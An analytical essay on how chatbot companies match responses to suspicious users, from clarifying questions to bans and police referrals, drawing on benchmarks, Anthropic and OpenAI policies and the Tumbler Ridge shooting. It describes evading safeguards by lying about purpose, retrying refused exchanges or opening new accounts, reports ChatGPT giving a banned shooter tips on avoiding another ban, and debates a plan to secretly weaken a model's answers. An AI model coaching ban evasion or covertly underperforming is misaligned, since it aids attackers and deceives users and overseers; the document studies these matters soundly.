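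OpenAI is stricter with end users of other companies' products. Each user is identified by a scrambled code, and when OpenAI blocks a code, the block applies to all of that code's future requests to GPT-5. The company says it can't currently reverse the block. A permanent block is easier to justify after an investigator has confirmed serious misuse than after an automated decision, even a high-confidence one. Attackers can wait for old flags to fade, which is a reason to keep confirmed findings longer than unchecked flags.

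## Responses matched to the strength of the suspicion

When a system flags a user as suspicious, the response can range from a polite question to a call to the police. Severe responses require stronger evidence because a wrongful ban or police visit can do lasting damage, while an unnecessary question wastes a few seconds. TurnGate's rewards reflect a similar tradeoff, but TurnGate can only pass or block a reply.

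### How sure a system has to be

The rule that sets a threshold for flagging from the costs of a false alarm and a missed attack can also set one for each response. Let *p* be the probability that a user is adversarial, *c*(fp) the cost of acting against a good-faith user and *c*(miss) the cost of not acting against an adversarial one. Acting is worthwhile when:

*p* > *c*(fp) / (*c*(fp) + *c*(miss))

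Suppose failing to act against an adversarial user does 50 units of harm. A clarifying question that does 1 unit of harm to a sincere user is then worthwhile if the probability that the user is adversarial is above 1/51, or about 2 percent. A refusal that does 5 units of harm to a sincere user is worthwhile above about 9 percent, and a ban that does 200 is worthwhile only above 80 percent.

These thresholds assume that the response prevents all the harm. If it prevents only a share *e*, the threshold rises:

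*p* > *c*(fp) / (*c*(fp) + *e* *c*(miss))

The threshold for asking a question is 1/11, or 9 percent, if the question deters one fraudster in five, and the threshold for refusing is 5/45, or 11 percent, if a refusal prevents 80 percent of the harm.

An operator should also compare each response with the next mildest one. A ban harms a sincere user by 195 units more than a refusal does. If the refusal already prevents 80 percent of the harm an adversarial user would do, the ban prevents only 10 more units. The ban is the better choice only if the probability that the user is adversarial is above 195/205, or about 95 percent. The threshold would be lower for a user who is likely to make many more attempts, because a ban could prevent those too.

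In the phishing example, suppose that fraudsters make up 1 percent of the people who send the first four messages and 60 percent of those who send all five. At turn 4, the probability of fraud is below every threshold, so the chatbot should answer. At turn 5, it is high enough to justify a question and a refusal but not a ban, so the chatbot should withhold the message to the outsider and ask who that person is.

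Suppose also that 90 percent of honest trainers and half of the fraudsters then give a plausible explanation. If the user gives one, the odds that they are a fraudster fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.5/0.9 = 0.83, a probability of 45 percent, and the chatbot should still withhold the message. If the user gives none, the probability rises to 88 percent, which is above the ban's threshold of 80 percent but below the 95 percent that applies when the chatbot can refuse instead.

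The rule works only if the risk score is an accurate probability. If just 40 percent of users with a score of 0.96 were adversarial, a ban on all of them would remove three sincere users for every two adversarial ones.

### The ladder of responses

The table lists eight responses, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Effect on a wrongly suspected user | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
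| Ask about the purpose | A short delay, and perhaps an intrusive question | The request looked doubtful, and a good story might help |
| Answer in general terms | Missing detail, which the user may not notice | Little, because the reply looks ordinary |
| Refuse one request | No answer to that request | Which request to reword |
| Pass to a weaker model | A worse answer | That a classifier reacted, if the switch is visible |
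| End the conversation | An interrupted task | That it's time to start again |
| Send to human review | A stranger reads private messages | Nothing, if the review is silent |
| Ban the account | Loss of the service and perhaps of past work | That the company has found this account |
| Tell the police | Possibly a frightening visit and a police record | Nothing until officers act |

An operator can combine these responses or add steps between them. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a warning screen and a 24-hour suspension for people who try to make ChatGPT produce sexual material involving children, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. OpenAI permanently bans repeat offenders. A mistaken one-day suspension does less damage than a mistaken ban, so it requires less certainty.

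### Asking about the purpose

The models in *Useless but Safe?*, the benchmark from April 2026, became more helpful once simulated users explained a harmless purpose. GPT-OSS-120B, the least helpful at first, supplied 10.5 percent of the information the user needed before the explanation and 52.5 percent after it. Thirteen of the 14 models supplied more when the user spread the explanation over the conversation than when the user stated the purpose in the first message. The users volunteered their explanations, so the benchmark doesn't test whether chatbots ask good questions.

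When users stated their purpose without repeating the request, the next reply supplied 16.4 percentage points more of the needed information than the model's average reply. Repeating the request with the purpose attached helped about as much but raised the harmfulness of the reply more than twice as much. Replies to users who complained or only reworded the request were 7.1 points less useful than average and no safer. A chatbot that asks what the information is for, instead of just refusing, therefore invites the most productive kind of answer rather than a complaint.

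But liars can also give innocent explanations for their requests. The researchers raise this objection themselves and respond that people validated the benchmark's innocent purposes. Even so, a liar who typed the same words would get the same replies.

The benchmark's harmfulness scores therefore also roughly indicate how much harmful help a user could get by lying. The next table shows the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply.

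| Model | First reply only | Whole conversation, with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 9.4% | 65.0% |

Some of the increase comes from conversation length rather than explanations, since a longer conversation gives a model more chances to produce a harmful reply. Differences between models still suggest that much of the danger is avoidable. Claude Haiku 4.5 more than doubled the useful information it gave, from 20.2 to 49.9 percent, with only a small increase in harmful replies.

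A chatbot can do this by giving users only what their stated purpose requires. If the security trainer says the outsider is a contractor, the chatbot could offer to draft a consent form for contractors who join the exercises. An honest trainer could use the form, but it wouldn't help a fraudster.

Long conversations about sensitive subjects are harder to handle well than single messages. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic tests whether Claude asks clarifying questions, among other things. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of the multi-turn scenarios, compared with 98.6 percent of single messages that showed a clear risk. For the older Opus 4.1, the figures were 56 and 97.2 percent.

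### Giving everyone the same limited answer

A chatbot can answer in general terms without accusing the user of anything. OpenAI, for example, wants ChatGPT to discuss violence with people who have historical, educational or preventive reasons, but to leave out operational detail that could help someone commit it.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and will not reconstruct them, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". Teenagers will also get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent.

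Under such a rule, liars gain nothing by inventing a reason for their request, but it also denies historians and journalists the details they need. The limits on discussing past attacks apply even to details available elsewhere online. Honest users can therefore still find much of what is withheld, but so can someone planning an attack.

### Written guidance on stated intent

Anthropic's constitution gives much more weight as evidence to a stated harmful purpose than to a claimed innocent one. Claude may stay wary after an open threat even if the user calls it a joke, and it should remember that innocent explanations can be false.

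This difference is justified because few people falsely announce a plan to kill someone, whereas almost anyone with a harmful plan would deny it. If 95 percent of people who were joking would say so afterwards, and 80 percent of people who were serious would also say they were joking, the claim reduces the odds of a real threat by only about a sixth. Staying wary makes the chatbot less helpful to people who were joking, but only until they start a new conversation.

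OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new section called "consider context carefully" covers how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that models should use this context proportionately and respect the user's privacy and control.

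In one of OpenAI's examples, a person is comparing job offers, and the model may assume that they still want the predictable hours they once mentioned, as long as it states the assumption and lets them correct it. If a model applied the same principle to suspicion, it would tell users that an earlier chat had made it cautious. A sincere user could then clear up the mistake, but an attacker would learn to open a new account. thezvi criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

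TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* reports that ChatGPT may answer even harmless-looking questions more cautiously if recent chats contain signs of possible violence. This could help with an attack spread over several chats, but it could also mean that a novelist who recently wrote a murder scene gets a vague answer to a question about door locks.

### Silent and visible fallback

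Anthropic's apps told users whenever Claude Opus 4.8 answered a flagged request, such as one about biology or cybersecurity, in place of Claude Fable 5. But when a request was about developing frontier language models, such as how to build the computer systems that train them, Anthropic planned to weaken Fable 5's answer without telling the user. Interconnects quotes Anthropic's list of methods, which included changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations and making small adjustments to its parameters.

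The plan caused an immediate outcry. Late the next day, Anthropic announced that it would visibly switch these users to Opus 4.8 too, according to Understanding AI.

Anthropic had defended the restriction itself as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. Secrecy could make such a restriction harder to evade. An attacker who sees a switch can reword the request until it no longer triggers one, but an attacker who gets a mediocre answer may think the question was at fault. A hidden safeguard also keeps a wrongly suspected user from feeling accused.

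The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, called a model that secretly becomes less capable "categorically misaligned". Anthropic was open about its safeguards in the other fields, so Lambert suspected that this measure protected its commercial lead. Understanding AI reported that other critics feared academics could no longer measure the model's abilities or rely on it for public-interest research. Lambert welcomed the reversal but thought it hadn't fully restored trust.

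The critics have the better argument, because secrecy would probably have hurt sincere users more than determined rivals. Anthropic had described the practice publicly, so a competing laboratory could have checked for it by comparing Fable 5's answers with those of other models. A student with one subscription might have followed bad advice for a week. Hidden mistakes are also harder to correct. The false alarm over "What is protein?" became public within a day because the user could see the switch.

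### Ending the conversation

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (August 2025) announced that the two models could end conversations in its consumer apps, mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but considers this an easy precaution in case it does. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 avoided harmful tasks, showed what looked like distress when users sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations when it could.

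Claude may end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic tells it not to end a conversation if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. After a conversation ends, the user can immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

These limits protect wrongly suspected users but make the feature a weak defence against attackers. The software used for the Crescendo attacks discarded refused exchanges and tried again, and a person could do the same here by editing a message. Someone with a hidden purpose may also stay polite and never give Claude a reason to end the chat.

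OpenAI's version, announced in October 2026, responds to a warning sign rather than to repeated failed redirections. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause their account after several such chats, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. A pause makes it harder to continue in a new chat, but it could cut off someone who is struggling with violent thoughts and wants help.

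Elliot Taylor, whose company ThroughLine connects chatbot users with helplines, described this danger in a Reuters interview carried by The Standard. If a chatbot shuts down after someone discloses a crisis, he said, nobody else knows about it and the person may still have no support. ThroughLine sells an alternative, so it has an interest in the argument, but Anthropic's exception for people at imminent risk reflects the same concern. The article also cites a 2025 New York University study, which found that stricter moderation had driven sympathisers of militant groups to less regulated services such as Telegram.

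A chatbot can instead keep talking and direct the user to human help. When a classifier detects a possible risk of suicide or self-harm, Claude's app shows a banner with contacts supplied by ThroughLine. ThroughLine is developing a similar service for people who show signs of violent extremism, which would combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental health services. It has not decided whether the service would alert the authorities.

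### Bans and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

When OpenAI bans someone for planning violence, it may also disable their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal, which limits the damage of a mistaken ban. Most bans involve only the company and the user.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a user in Canada who had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police, according to 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026), which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The leaders decided not to because they saw no credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026, the same person carried out a shooting at a school in Tumbler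 Ridge, British Columbia, and killed eight people.

When OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first ChatGPT account, the ban alerted the shooter but not the police. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the shooter had used a second account. ChatGPT reportedly gave the shooter tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026).

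### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described the company's changes in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. Its referral criteria now cover users who pose a risk of imminent violence even if they don't discuss the target, means and timing in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

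OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who return, and regularly reassess the thresholds of its automated systems. It had begun revising its referral criteria months before the letter. O'Leary doesn't mention any review of accounts the company banned under the old criteria, so the change may help only with new cases.

The minister, Evan Solomon, responded that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out these commitments, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California. The provincial attorney general complained that the company had refused to hand over the conversations, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). Without them, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's decision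 was reasonable given what it knew at the time.

### When to tell the police

Weighing the harm of a missed killing against the harm of a needless police visit supports reporting on fairly weak evidence. Suppose that the killing is 10,000 times as bad as the visit, and that a report would prevent it one time in ten. Reporting is then justified when the probability of a killing exceeds 1 / (1 + 0.1 × 10,000), or about 0.1 percent, which is far below what most people would call a credible threat.

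The police may also know things that a chatbot company doesn't. In the Tumbler Ridge case, officers had visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns, so a report about violent messages could have meant more to them than to OpenAI's staff.

At a probability of 0.1 percent, however, 999 of every 1,000 reports would concern people who would never kill anyone. Many might be writing fiction or describing thoughts they would never act on. That many reports could overwhelm the police, and people in distress might stop confiding in a chatbot. Either effect would mean that reporting prevents less violence than the calculation assumes. OpenAI says it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that needless police involvement can cause a person and their family. In 2025, it did not automatically refer cases of self-harm to the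 police, partly to protect privacy, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*.

Explicit threats against a particular person are easier to judge. bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, citing the German newspaper Bild, describes a man who told ChatGPT in detail how he intended to kidnap, rape and kill a former girlfriend. OpenAI's system flagged the messages, an employee reviewed them, and the company told the FBI. A court sentenced the man to eight years' probation and banned him from contacting the woman or owning firearms.

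Since July 2026, OpenAI has also notified parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. But ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to a report by the non-profit Common Sense Media cited by CNA.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Constantin. Judging whether the new criteria are too strict or too loose would also require knowing how many referrals proved needless and how many banned users who weren't referred later became violent. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with data and anonymised examples from the second half of 2026.
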